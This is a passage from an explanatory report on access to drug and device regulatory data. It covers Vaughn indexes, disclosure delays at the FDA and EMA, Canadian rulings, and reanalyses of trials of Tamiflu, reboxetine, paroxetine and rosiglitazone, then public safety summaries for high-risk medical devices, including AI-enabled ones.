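A requester who goes to court is at a disadvantage because, unlike the agency, they haven't read the documents. In *Vaughn v Rosen* (1973), a law professor sued for government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The appeals court in Washington complained that neither he nor the judges could test the government's sweeping claims, and ordered the agency to itemise what it was withholding and give a specific justification for each part.

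Agencies now routinely produce such lists, called Vaughn indexes, in freedom of information cases. In its entry for the heart pill, the FDA might state that it removed a two-page table of dropouts by treatment group under Exemption 4, because a competitor could use it to plan a trial. The researcher still can't see the table, but she can argue that dropout numbers are standard information or that the company has already presented them at a conference. The judge can also read the table privately if the entry seems doubtful.

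The main drawback is that an agency normally prepares the index only after someone has sued, so a researcher without a lawyer may never see one. A vague index also isn't much help, since an agency can fill hundreds of rows with the same sentence about competitive harm.

### How fast must the regulator release the pages?

A right to documents is less useful if they arrive years late. After the FDA licensed Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine in August 2021, a group of doctors and scientists asked for the data behind the decision and then sued. The FDA estimated the file at more than 329,000 pages and proposed to process 500 a month, which would have taken about 55 years. It said the responsible office had only ten employees, who had to check each page for confidential and personal information.

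In January 2022 Mark Pittman, a federal judge in Texas, ordered the FDA to produce 55,000 pages a month after a smaller first batch. He later adjusted the schedule, but the work still took months instead of decades. His order did not change what the FDA could redact. The agency found more staff for redaction when the court insisted, although those people then weren't available for other requests.

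EMA has also been slow, though less so. The European Ombudsman found that a researcher asked EMA for 32 trial reports in May 2014, and that by September 2016 the agency had released about 22,000 pages. That is roughly 900 pages a month from the first release.

Prescrire has documented how EMA's procedures add to the delay. EMA usually gives a company ten working days to sue before releasing a document, and it won't start a new request until it has closed the requester's previous one. In 2019 Prescrire waited 91 working days for an 11-page scan of a medicine's packaging. EMA counted this as 16 days because it excluded time in the queue and the ten days for a possible lawsuit.

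A journalist complained to the Ombudsman that EMA was using the queue to deter requests. In 2019 the Ombudsman found no maladministration and noted that drug companies, which submit the most requests, suffer the longest delays. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of favouritism, but a company can wait more easily than a bulletin trying to warn doctors about a side effect.

### Can a regulator make researchers promise secrecy?

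In an ordinary Canadian request for government records, a company that objects has to prove that an exemption applies. It can show that the information is a trade secret, that it is confidential and the company has consistently treated it that way, or that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause harm. The Supreme Court of Canada applied these rules in *Merck Frosst v Canada* (2012), a case about Merck's asthma drug Singulair, and ruled against the company. It held that the risk of harm must be well above a mere possibility, although a company needn't prove that harm is more likely than not.

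A second route opened in 2014, when Parliament passed a drug safety law known as Vanessa's Law. It lets the health minister share a company's confidential business information, without the company's consent, with people who work to protect or promote public health. Peter Doshi, a critic of the FDA's integrated review, used it to ask for unpublished trial reports on two flu drugs and three vaccines against human papillomavirus. Health Canada would share them only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused.

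In *Doshi v Canada* (2018), the Federal Court found the department's blanket insistence on secrecy unreasonable and ordered it to release the reports. Parliament had passed the law partly to make trials more transparent, and the department's secrecy worked against that purpose. A researcher bound to secrecy might find an error in a trial but be unable to show readers the evidence.

The European Ombudsman had proposed a similar compromise in the Nordic Cochrane case, when he suggested that EMA could give the researchers private access for their study. EMA replied that its rules gave it no basis for a confidentiality agreement, and it eventually released the documents under the ordinary access rules. Private access may still be better than none when material is dangerous to publish, but the trial reports in these cases weren't.

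Canada changed its regulations in 2019 so that most clinical information in a drug submission stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its decision. The exceptions are information the company didn't rely on to support the drug's proposed use and test methods that only that company uses. This is nearly the opposite of the presumption PTC wanted. Health Canada can release a routine trial report without arguing about each table, and a company can protect only the information that falls under one of the two exceptions.

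The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good evidence of harm, as is often true of old or routine trial reports.

| Legal route | Who has to prove what | Can public interest override confidentiality? |
|---|---|---|
| EU access request | A company opposing release must show foreseeable harm from specific passages before EMA decides; EMA must show it if it refuses | Yes, if the requester shows a specific need |
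| US freedom of information request | The agency must show that the information is confidential and that it foresees harm | No separate weighing under Exemption 4 |
| Canadian access request | A company opposing release must prove that an exemption applies | Yes, for health or safety, but not for trade secrets |
| Canadian request under Vanessa's Law | The researcher must show that the work protects or promotes public health | The minister may release confidential data for that purpose |

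## What changed when outsiders obtained full trial reports?

Once EMA changed its access policy in 2010, outside researchers could read clinical study reports that few people beyond the companies and regulators had seen. The best-known result concerns oseltamivir, the flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. Governments had stockpiled it partly because they believed it kept people out of hospital. Researchers who read the full reports concluded that Roche's trials hadn't shown this, though a second analysis, which Roche funded, concluded that the trials did show it.

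### Ten trials behind a stockpile

Before the flu pandemic of 2009, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu. Its health department expected the drug to reduce hospital admissions and save lives. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (2012), Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar traced most such claims by American, Australian and European authorities to a single paper from 2003. Kaiser and colleagues had pooled ten trials that Roche ran in the late 1990s and reported fewer complications and hospital admissions among patients who took the drug.

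The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence, repeated the claim about complications in its 2008 review. In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the reviewers had taken it from Kaiser's paper without analysing the data themselves. Four of Kaiser's co-authors worked for Roche and a fifth was its paid consultant. *Complications* (Cohen, 2009) reports that only two of the ten trials had appeared as journal articles. Seven of the others were conference papers or abstracts, and one was data in Roche's files. Hayashi suspected that these eight unpublished trials accounted for most of the effect.

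The FDA knew about the same trials and had reached the opposite conclusion. When it approved Tamiflu in 1999, it decided Roche hadn't shown that the drug reduced complications, and it required the label to say so. In 2000 it cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. Yet *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* pointed out that EMA told doctors in its summary that Tamiflu significantly reduced complications.

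Anyone could have compared the two texts and seen that the regulators disagreed about a main reason for buying the drug. But readers couldn't settle the question from the public documents, because neither regulator had explained the difference. The FDA also never challenged other parts of the US government when they made bolder claims than the drug's label allowed.

### Four years of requests

Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the data in 2009. In October, Roche replied that it had already given its study reports to another group and that the new request might conflict with that group's work. It also offered a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the reviewers from revealing the data or the agreement's existence, which they declined to sign.

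In December the *BMJ* published their doubts alongside *Neuraminidase inhibitors* (Doshi, 2009), which described the failed attempt to get the data. Roche then promised that within days it would release full study reports on the ten trials. Over the next year and a half it sent about 3,200 pages, which turned out to be only parts of the reports. Its reasons for withholding the rest kept changing. It questioned the reviewers' independence, objected that they were copying journalists into emails, and finally, in April 2011, told them they had all the detail they needed.

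Doshi and colleagues accept that one of Roche's conditions was fair. Roche had asked to see a full analysis plan before it would consider sharing reports on further trials. The reviewers sent the plan in December 2010, but Roche still didn't send the reports.

EMA was more helpful and released tens of thousands of pages in 2011. But it lacked the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them. Prescrire adds that the forms describing individual patients' side effects were also missing. A right of access to a regulator's files covers only what the regulator has collected. Roche handed over the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by the *BMJ*.

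A clinical study report describes the same trial as a journal article, but it also includes the protocol, the plan for analysing the results and hundreds of detailed tables. The partial reports the reviewers had by 2012 showed that serious side effects had occurred in trials whose published articles reported none. The reviewers also learned what was in the placebo capsules and could check whether Roche had been entitled to analyse infected patients separately, a question that became central to the later dispute.

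### What did the full reports show?

The review appeared as *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014). The team obtained 107 clinical study reports on oseltamivir and a similar drug, zanamivir. The formal analysis of oseltamivir covered 20 trials and 9,623 people.

In adults, oseltamivir shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. Otherwise healthy children recovered 29 hours sooner, but children with asthma recovered no faster. The drug worked better as a preventive. About 33 people had to take it to prevent one case of flu with symptoms, or seven when someone in the household was already ill.

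The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions, but the 95% confidence interval extended almost a percentage point in either direction. Very few people in these trials went to hospital, so a range that wide could include a worthwhile benefit.

The evidence on pneumonia was weak for a different reason. Oseltamivir reduced reported cases by one percentage point, but most of these were reported by patients and never confirmed. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. None of the treatment trials defined pneumonia or reported on cases confirmed by X-ray. A summary, or even a good assessment report, could easily have given the number of pneumonia cases without revealing these problems.

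The harms were clearer. For every 28 adults treated, one extra person felt nauseous, and for every 22, one extra person vomited. Among those taking the drug to prevent illness, about one extra psychiatric event occurred for every 94 people.

British media reported that the government had wasted over £500 million on its Tamiflu stockpile. Social Science Space's *Tamiflu and the Ethics of the British Medical Journal* (2014) blamed the coverage on competition between journals, credulous reporters and the Cochrane Collaboration, which it described as having become fanatical. The headlines did go further than the review, in which Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials couldn't settle whether the drug prevents complications, not that it doesn't.

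### The analysis that Roche funded

In January 2015 *The Lancet* published a rival analysis, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, by Dobson, Whitley, Pocock and Monto. They had data on each of 4,328 patients in nine Roche trials, which is more detailed than the tables in a study report. The MUGAS foundation funded the work through an unrestricted grant from Roche. Neither MUGAS nor Roche had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish, according to the acknowledgement that CEBM (2015) reproduces. Roche supplied the data and answered questions about it.

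The table compares the two teams' results for adults who took oseltamivir as a treatment. "Points" are percentage points.

| Outcome | Jefferson and colleagues, 2014 | Dobson and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients counted for benefits | Everyone enrolled | Mainly those with confirmed flu |
| Symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter | 25.2 hours shorter (17.8 among everyone enrolled) |
| Chest complications | Unverified pneumonia down 1 point | Complications needing antibiotics down 3.8 points |
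| Hospital admissions | No significant difference | Down from 1.7% to 0.6% |
| Nausea | Up 3.7 points | Up 3.7 points |
| Vomiting | Up 4.6 points | Up 4.7 points |
| Psychiatric effects | More at the higher dose in two trials | No effect found |

The teams agree almost exactly on nausea and vomiting, and they agree on symptoms if they count the same patients. They disagree mainly about complications and hospital admissions, largely because of whether they count everyone in the trial or only those who actually had flu.

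Counting only infected patients could bias the comparison, even though an antiviral can't help someone who has a different illness. Roche's trials confirmed some infections by checking whether a patient's antibodies had risen fourfold by about day 30, and Jefferson and colleagues found that such a rise was less common among people taking oseltamivir. If the drug itself dampens the antibody response, some infected people in the treated group will test negative and be excluded, while similar people on placebo remain. The groups being compared are then no longer the ones created by randomization. With so few hospital admissions, moving a handful of patients could change the result.

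*Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 trials with 6,166 infected patients, including newer trials that Roche hadn't sponsored. Overall, patients taking oseltamivir were 21% less likely to be admitted to hospital, but the confidence interval ran from 52% less likely to 29% more likely. In Roche's trials alone, the drug appeared to halve admissions among infected patients. When the researchers counted everyone enrolled in those trials, the reduction shrank to 32% and was no longer statistically significant.

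Hanula and colleagues suggested other explanations too. Modern tests may pick up milder infections, and resistance to the drug has grown since Roche's trials. They concluded with moderate certainty that oseltamivir has little or no effect on admissions, and called for a larger trial in people at high risk. Only 0.8% of the untreated patients went to hospital. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 75,000 people to confirm a 21% reduction in a risk that small, so the old trials probably couldn't have answered the question however well anyone analysed them.

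### What about people who are already very ill?

Defenders of the stockpiles also cited studies of hospital patients. *Effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors in reducing mortality in patients admitted to hospital* (2014) combined records of people hospitalised in the 2009 pandemic and linked treatment to fewer deaths. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* relied on such evidence to recommend stockpiling oseltamivir for severe cases, but acknowledged that nobody had explained how a drug with a modest effect in healthy people could prevent so many deaths in the severely ill.

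In these studies, doctors chose whom to treat, and patients who died quickly were less likely to receive the drug. Either could make the drug look better than it is. In March 2026, Peter Sandercock, chair of the committee monitoring RECOVERY, a large British trial, wrote that the randomised evidence on deaths was weak and based on 74 patients (Sandercock, 2026).

Another trial, REMAP-CAP, then reported on 443 people with severe flu who needed organ support. Oseltamivir was ineffective in critically ill patients, according to UMC Utrecht, the trial's European sponsor. According to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*, Australian intensive care units had already been advised to pause the drug while the investigators prepared their results. RECOVERY's investigators kept enrolling critically ill patients in their trial, arguing that a major unrecognised harm was possible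 but would be very surprising. In August 2026, CIDRAP's *Oseltamivir cuts risk of flu-related ICU admission, shortens hospital stays in kids* described another observational study, which linked the drug to a 31% lower risk of intensive care admission in children.

The full reports therefore corrected the public record and showed what Roche's trials had and hadn't measured. Only new trials could answer the remaining medical questions.

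### Reboxetine: an agency that refused to guess

The German institute IQWiG obtained the reports on reboxetine, an antidepressant sold by Pfizer, by making its verdict depend on them. When Pfizer wouldn't supply a complete set of trials, IQWiG said in a 2009 draft report that it could not conclude from partial evidence that the drug was beneficial. Pfizer handed over the clinical study reports only after an intense public debate, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

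Eyding and colleagues at IQWiG published the results in the *BMJ* in 2010. They analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients and found that data on 74% of these patients were unpublished. The odds of recovering from depression were 17% higher on reboxetine than on placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 9% lower to 51% higher. The drug did worse than the more common antidepressants it was tested against. The published trials had overstated its benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

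The study reports mattered here because they included trials that journal readers didn't know about. An assessment report listing every trial and its main result might have been enough to expose the problem, as the FDA's reviews were for other antidepressants, but none was available. EMA had published no EPAR because national regulators had authorised reboxetine in Europe, and the FDA had no approval package because it had never approved the drug. The UK regulator later reviewed the evidence and kept the drug on the market for severe depression, which shows that people can disagree about what to do even when they see the same complete data.

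As with patients' outcomes, IQWiG found that study reports covered 12 basic items of trial methods and results far more completely (90%) than registry entries (51%) or journal articles (46%).

### Study 329: reading the patients' own forms

The company now called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tested paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil and Seroxat, in 275 depressed adolescents in a trial known as Study 329. A 2001 journal article presented the drug as safe and effective. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials in children. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents from litigation showed that a communications company had drafted the article from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the article's named authors.

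*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial following its original protocol. After eight weeks, scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on the older drug imipramine, and 9.1 on placebo. These differences could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.20). Neither drug beat placebo on any outcome specified in the protocol.

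To check the harms, the team needed the case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient. GSK approved their analysis plan and gave them access through a remote computer system. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* describes how the team examined the forms for 34% of the participants and found that the company had classified some suicidal behaviour under milder terms such as "mood lability". Their reanalysis found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine than the original article suggested.

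A careful assessment report could have exposed the failure on efficacy, because the assessor only had to compare the results with the protocol. It probably wouldn't have exposed the relabelled events unless the assessor had gone back to the forms. Even the clinical study report wasn't enough, because its tables already used the company's labels. In the invented heart pill trial, a statistician who suspects that the company recorded heart attacks as "chest discomfort" would also need the forms.

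### Rosiglitazone: what short summaries can reveal

In 2004, as part of its settlement with New York over paroxetine, GSK agreed to post its trial results online. The register also covered its other drugs, including rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes drug approved in the US in 1999 and in Europe in 2000. Regulators had relied heavily on the drug's effect on blood sugar, and Doshi and colleagues note that the main trials lost too many patients and provided too little information about illness and death.

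Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, used the register to look for heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone. Their 2007 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* pooled 42 trials, most of them unpublished, with about 28,000 patients. It found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98% higher. EMA suspended rosiglitazone in 2010, and the FDA restricted its use.

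For most of these trials, Nissen and Wolski had only summaries, not full study reports. The summaries gave the number of patients and heart attacks in each group, which was enough because the register was complete and each trial was too small to show the danger on its own. An EPAR or approval package wouldn't have been enough, since many of the trials took place after approval. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used the register in the same way, taking all the paroxetine trials from it for *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*.

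But relying on summaries also made the finding fragile. There were 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups, which were smaller overall. Adding up all the patients gives a slightly lower rate on the drug, about 0.55% compared with 0.59%. The excess appears only when each trial's treated patients are compared with that trial's control group, which is the right method. But a few reclassified events could have changed the result, and the researchers couldn't check individual cases or see when they had occurred. GSK's own trial of 4,447 patients later found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, though it left the question of heart attacks open. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug after outside experts re-examined that trial's records.

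### Publication without a request

In all four cases, outsiders needed a lawsuit, public pressure or years of persistence. EMA's Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, was meant to make this unnecessary for new applications. Under the policy, EMA publishes the company's overview and summaries of its clinical evidence, along with the study reports, including their protocols and statistical methods. It doesn't publish data on individual patients. Readers must register, and to download files they must also agree to use them only for non-commercial purposes and not to try to identify patients.

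Prescrire reports that EMA published documents on 141 procedures in 2017 and 2018. EMA suspended the programme in late 2018, citing the work of moving from London to Amsterdam after Britain voted to leave the EU. For almost five years, it published documents only on Covid-19 products. It resumed wider publication in September 2023, starting with new active substances.

EMA and Prescrire also give different accounts of how much companies are allowed to remove. EMA reported that in the policy's first year it rejected about three-quarters of the cuts companies proposed on commercial grounds, and that only 0.01% of the pages contained such cuts. Prescrire found that more than half of a report of almost 26,000 pages on the diabetes drug Jardiance had been blacked out. Both can be true, because long study reports contain many pages about individual patients, which companies remove to protect privacy,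 but readers who want to reassess side effects still lose that information.

Companies had heavily redacted a third of the 257-page clinical overview for the Covid-19 vaccine Comirnaty and almost half of a 2,000-page study report. Most of the affected chapters dealt with side effects or why people had left the trial. The stated reason was that publishing interim results could bias a trial still in progress. Prescrire asked why, in that case, only the data on side effects were missing. The stated reason is legitimate only while a trial is running, so a redaction statement could give the date on which the agency will restore the text.

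Policy 0070 also does little to make information public about drugs already on sale. After a death linked to selexipag, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, EMA published only a few lines. Prescrire requested and received a 79-page report that analysed such deaths and included the company's answers to EMA's questions.

Health Canada's scheme, which began in 2019, is broader in some respects. The department aims to publish the clinical information within 120 days of its decision, and the scheme covers applications that it refused or that companies withdrew late in the review. Researchers can also ask for information on older drugs, which matters because, as Doshi and colleagues pointed out in 2012, most drugs on the market date from a time when regulators kept the data secret.

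### Does anyone read the files?

In 2012, Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other independent groups whose reviews relied mainly on clinical study reports or similar regulatory documents. They thought that few researchers had heard of the reports and that the reports' length put others off. EMA counted about 3,600 users and 80,000 downloads in the first year of Policy 0070, but these figures don't show whether anyone checked what they downloaded.

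The better argument for publication is that many others can use one group's work. Cochrane's reviewers posted the study reports behind their 2014 review online. Nine years later, Hanula and colleagues took eight unpublished Roche trials from the *BMJ*'s collection. They searched the descriptions of serious side effects for patients who had gone to hospital, then used the patients' identification numbers to find their flu tests. Without those numbers in the *BMJ*'s copies, they couldn't have worked out which hospital patients had flu. Le Noury and colleagues also posted their documents, so anyone who doubts their conclusions can repeat the work.

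A regulator also can't know in advance which reports outsiders will need. Few people would have prioritized Roche's trials from the late 1990s before governments began stockpiling the drug.

### Can outsiders be trusted with the data?

Companies worry that opponents will search thousands of tables for one alarming number, and regulators had similar concerns. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), from EMA and three national agencies, accepted that access should widen but wanted independent analysts to meet the same standards as companies.

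Outsiders also have interests. Two of the researchers who reanalysed Study 329 had worked as experts in legal cases over antidepressants, including cases against GSK. They declared this, and they had fixed their analysis plan before they saw the patient data. Doshi and colleagues recommend requiring analysts to register their plans publicly in advance, which would make it harder for analysts to search for the result they want. The same rule would be useful for company-funded work such as the *Lancet* analysis. Registration can't prevent careless reading, and regulators can do little about that except publish enough context.

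The FDA's release of the files on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine shows how disclosure can go wrong. The first pages it sent in November 2021 to the doctors and scientists who had sued included a Pfizer report on suspected side effects in the vaccine's first months of use. It listed 42,086 cases, 1,223 of them fatal. These were reported deaths after vaccination, whatever the cause, at a time when many countries were vaccinating their oldest and sickest people first. Social media users nevertheless claimed that the vaccine had killed 1,223 people.

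To judge whether 1,223 was a lot, a reader needed to know how many doses Pfizer had shipped. The report gave that number, but the FDA had blacked it out as confidential commercial information. The number, which the agency released the following year, was about 126 million.

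## Can a short public summary show whether a medical device is safe?

Both the US and the EU require a short public summary for the riskiest medical devices, such as heart valves and stents, with set headings that determine what it covers. Outsiders can use the summary to find weaknesses in a device's main study, but they can't use it to establish that the device is safe, because they have to trust whoever chose the contents. In the US the regulator is responsible for the text, and in the EU the manufacturer writes it.

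### The FDA's summary for high-risk devices

American companies have two main ways to bring such devices to market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. A company can run clinical studies and apply for premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Or it can show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The second route, called 510(k), is cheaper and faster and usually requires no clinical data.

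When the FDA approves a device by the first route, federal law requires it to publish a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template* describes this as the agency's own document. The company may supply a first draft, but the FDA reviewer has to put it into the standard format. Under the template, the summary should include negative as well as positive evidence and must not include claims that the clinical results don't support. The agency is therefore responsible for every sentence, though a reader can't tell which ones the company drafted.

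The template has 17 headings. For each laboratory or animal test, the reviewer gives the purpose, method, pass mark and result, leaving out trade secrets. The clinical section covers the study's design, its main outcomes, the side effects and their rates, and results for groups such as women or older patients. The summary also lists alternative treatments and notes whether the company has withdrawn the device from any market for safety reasons. If an outside advisory panel met, the summary includes its votes. If the FDA rejected any of the panel's recommendations, it must explain why.

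The reviewer must also state how many of the enrolled patients were available for the final analysis. Suppose a heart valve was tested in 300 patients, and 40 of them were missing by the last check-up. Of the other 260, 26 had a serious complication, a rate of 10%, which is below the study's limit of 15%. A statistician can work out from these numbers that the rate would be 22% if all the missing patients had complications, and that the valve would exceed its limit only if at least half of them did, five times the rate among the rest. That would probably reassure her, but she may not learn from the summary whether the FDA did the same calculation.

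Devices cleared by the 510(k) route have a much less detailed summary, which the company writes. Under the rule in the federal code (eCFR), it compares the new device's design, materials, chemical composition and energy source with those of an older device. It has to include performance data only if the finding that the two devices are equivalent also relied on them. If nobody tested the older device in a proper trial, the resemblance is weak evidence of safety. The People's Pharmacy's *How Safe and Effective Are Medical Devices?* reports that researchers who examined 50 devices cleared this way found adequate public information on only 16% of them.

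### Comparing the summaries with medical journals

*Selective reporting in trials of high risk cardiovascular devices* (Chang, Dhruva and colleagues, 2015) compared the FDA's approval documents with journal articles for all 106 heart and circulation devices that the agency approved from 2000 to 2010. By January 2013, journals had published 86 (49%) of the 177 studies described in those documents. The published studies covered only 60 of the devices, so a doctor searching the journals would have found none of the studies behind the approval of the other 46.

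Published studies often didn't match the FDA's account. The FDA documents listed 152 primary outcomes for these studies. The articles omitted 15 of them and didn't identify another 43 as primary. The results were identical for 69 outcomes, similar for 35 and substantially different for 17. The researchers couldn't compare the remaining 31. The number of patients differed in 22 studies, in one case by 181.

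TCTMD's *Data Submitted to FDA in Support of Cardiovascular Devices Often Differ* (2015) mentions that Medtronic's Talent thoracic stent looked better in the FDA's summary than in the published article. The antidepressant studies might lead readers to expect the journal article to be more favorable.

In *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*, Swanson, Johnston and Ross (2021) studied the 165 main trials behind heart devices approved from 2005 to 2020. They grouped the trials by whether each finished before or after the 2007 law on trial registration took effect.

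| | Finished before the law | Finished after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Main trials | 48 | 117 |
| Registered publicly | 24 (50%) | 115 (98%) |
| Posted results in the public register | 7 (15%) | 98 (84%) |
| Published in a journal | 28 (58%) | 100 (85%) |
| Journal gave the same primary outcome and result as the FDA | 24 of 28 (86%) | 96 of 100 (96%) |

The last row looks much better than the 2015 findings, partly because Swanson and colleagues used an easier test. They counted a trial as matching if the article reported one of its primary effectiveness outcomes correctly, whereas Chang and colleagues checked every primary outcome and included less important studies.

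The FDA's summaries gave a primary effectiveness outcome and its result for all 165 trials, including the 37 that no journal had published. IQWiG applied a stricter test to EPARs, looking for full results. The FDA's summaries also included unfavorable results. Swanson and colleagues judged from the FDA's wording that the agency considered ten of the trials negative, although it approved the devices.

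Neither study compared the summaries with the confidential applications. A company can draft the first version of the summary and also pay for the trial that the journal reports, so the studies would have missed anything left out of both the summary and the journal article.

### The EU's summary, written by the manufacturer

Until recently, manufacturers could start selling a device in the EU without making any clinical data public, as *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* explains. Article 32 of the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, now requires a Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance for implants and class III devices, the highest risk class. The rest of the manufacturer's file stays confidential.

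Manufacturers in the EU need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that checks devices against the regulation, rather than approval from an EU agency. The European Commission notes that most notified bodies are private and for-profit, and manufacturers pay their fees. The notified body must also "validate" the summary. The MDCG, a group of EU governments' representatives, says in its guide *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022) that this means checking that the summary is accurate, includes everything required and agrees with the manufacturer's file. The notified body checks only one language version. For some lower-risk implants, it may publish the summary first and validate it later.

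The guide requires the manufacturer to cover favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive data. The manufacturer should also summarise every clinical study of the device done before certification, including how many patients completed it. If the certificate relied on data from a similar device, the summary should name that device and its maker.

Manufacturers must also quantify risks. The guide asks them to state the time period covered, such as five years after implantation, and whether any figures rely on incidents that people happened to report.

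The manufacturer must keep the summary up to date and, for most of these devices, review it at least once a year. It should include safety recalls and questions that further studies have yet to answer. The FDA's summary, by contrast, describes the evidence at the time of approval.

The summary includes a separate section for patients if they will receive an implant card or use a class III device themselves. The guide tells manufacturers not to mislead patients about the strength of the evidence, even by omission. It recommends testing the text on lay people but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

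The summary doesn't include the certifier's opinion. A notified body might spend months questioning the heart valve company about its 40 missing patients, but the guide has no heading for those questions or the answers. The company could mention the missing patients as a limitation of its study, and the notified body could validate the summary without readers learning that the notified body had been worried.

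### Can the public find these summaries?

The summaries belong in Eudamed, the EU's device database. Four of its six modules became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to the Irish regulator HPRA's *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026). Since then, notified bodies have had to upload summaries when they register new certificates. Under the plan in MDCG's *Management of SS(C)P in EUDAMED after mandatory use* (2026), manufacturers would take over this job in October and have until 27 February 2027 to upload summaries for devices already on sale. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2026-4* puts that deadline a month later. In December 2026, a missing summary may therefore mean only that the manufacturer hasn't uploaded it yet.

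The summary is also supposed to direct readers to any study reports in Eudamed. But the law firm Osborne Clarke reported that Eudamed's module for clinical investigations was still under development when the Commission declared the first four modules ready.

These delays probably explain why there seems to be no published study yet of how many European summaries are available, how complete they are, or whether patients understand them. Manufacturers' own websites are a poor substitute. *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources* found no safety information about the implants on the websites of 16 companies that make hip and knee implants. BSI, a notified body, predicts in *Summary of safety and clinical performance* that readers will be able to compare the clinical evidence for competing devices directly once the summaries are public.

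The rules may be weakened before anyone can test that prediction. In December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the summary's patient section and its separate validation, and requiring summaries only for devices whose files notified bodies assess systematically. Some implants and class III devices would be exempt if they used well-established technology (Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025)). The consumer group BEUC wants the EU to keep requiring summaries for at least the devices now covered (BEUC's *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026)). A European Parliament committee published its draft report on the proposal on 1 July 2026, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly July 2026* (2026).

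Validating a summary is cheap compared with the research it covers, although cost is the Commission's main reason for leaving summaries unchecked. European Commission staff estimated a median fee of €2,745 for validating a summary and €2,407 for checking an update. In the same analysis, they put the cost of establishing clinical evidence for a new implant or class III device at €1.5 million. Drafting and translation cost extra, but that is a better reason to shorten the summary than to leave it unchecked.

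The Commission also argues that notified bodies receive the draft summary anyway, as part of the manufacturer's file. But they might not compare it with the evidence unless they were required to.

### What fixed headings gain and lose

If every summary answers the same questions, outsiders can compare many devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* describes a review by Dhruva, Bero and Redberg of the 123 studies behind 78 heart devices that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2007. About two-thirds of the applications were approved on the basis of a single study. Only 27% of the studies were randomised and 14% blinded, and 88% of the primary outcomes were indirect measures of patients' health. A reader of one summary might excuse a small, unblinded study as unavoidable for that device, but such weaknesses are harder to excuse when they are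 common across 78 devices.

Fixed headings can also show readers what evidence is missing. If nobody analysed a device's results by age, the FDA's template gives the reviewer a sentence that says so. EMA's own overviews of cancer drugs had no such prompt, and most didn't mention missing evidence on survival, so requiring a statement about missing evidence can matter as much as having an independent author.

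The FDA's template supplies the conclusion that the data support a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The reviewer adds the reasons and can discuss uncertainty, but the template has no heading for disagreement among staff, so the published text could be much the same whether the team was divided or unanimous.

A summary can also shorten or omit evidence that didn't support the device. The FDA tells reviewers to concentrate on the study that supported the decision and to describe others that were central to it, so an early study that went badly might be left out. The European guide is stricter on paper, because it asks for every clinical study of the device done before certification.

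Who writes the summary matters most when someone has to make a judgment against the company. If investigators had financial ties to the company, the FDA checks whether those ties affected the results, and its template includes wording for cases where they raised doubts about the data. A manufacturer is unlikely to volunteer such doubts about its own trial. The European summary is best read as a list of claims the company can later be held to, since misleading information can lead to legal action.

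### What do the summaries say about AI-enabled devices?

Software that reads scans or predicts illness may work well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere. Yet neither the FDA's template for high-risk devices nor the European guide has a heading for training data.

Many AI devices don't get either of these summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's public summaries of cleared AI devices. The researchers looked for the study design, measures of accuracy such as sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the software catches), effects on patients such as survival, and any assessment of safety or bias. Six people extracted the data, and the team met regularly to settle disagreements. If the summaries had standard fields for these items, the team could have done much of that work by copying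 the entries.

The 510(k) comparison with an older device is especially weak for AI. Two programs can have the same purpose and a similar design but fail on different patients because their developers trained them on different data.

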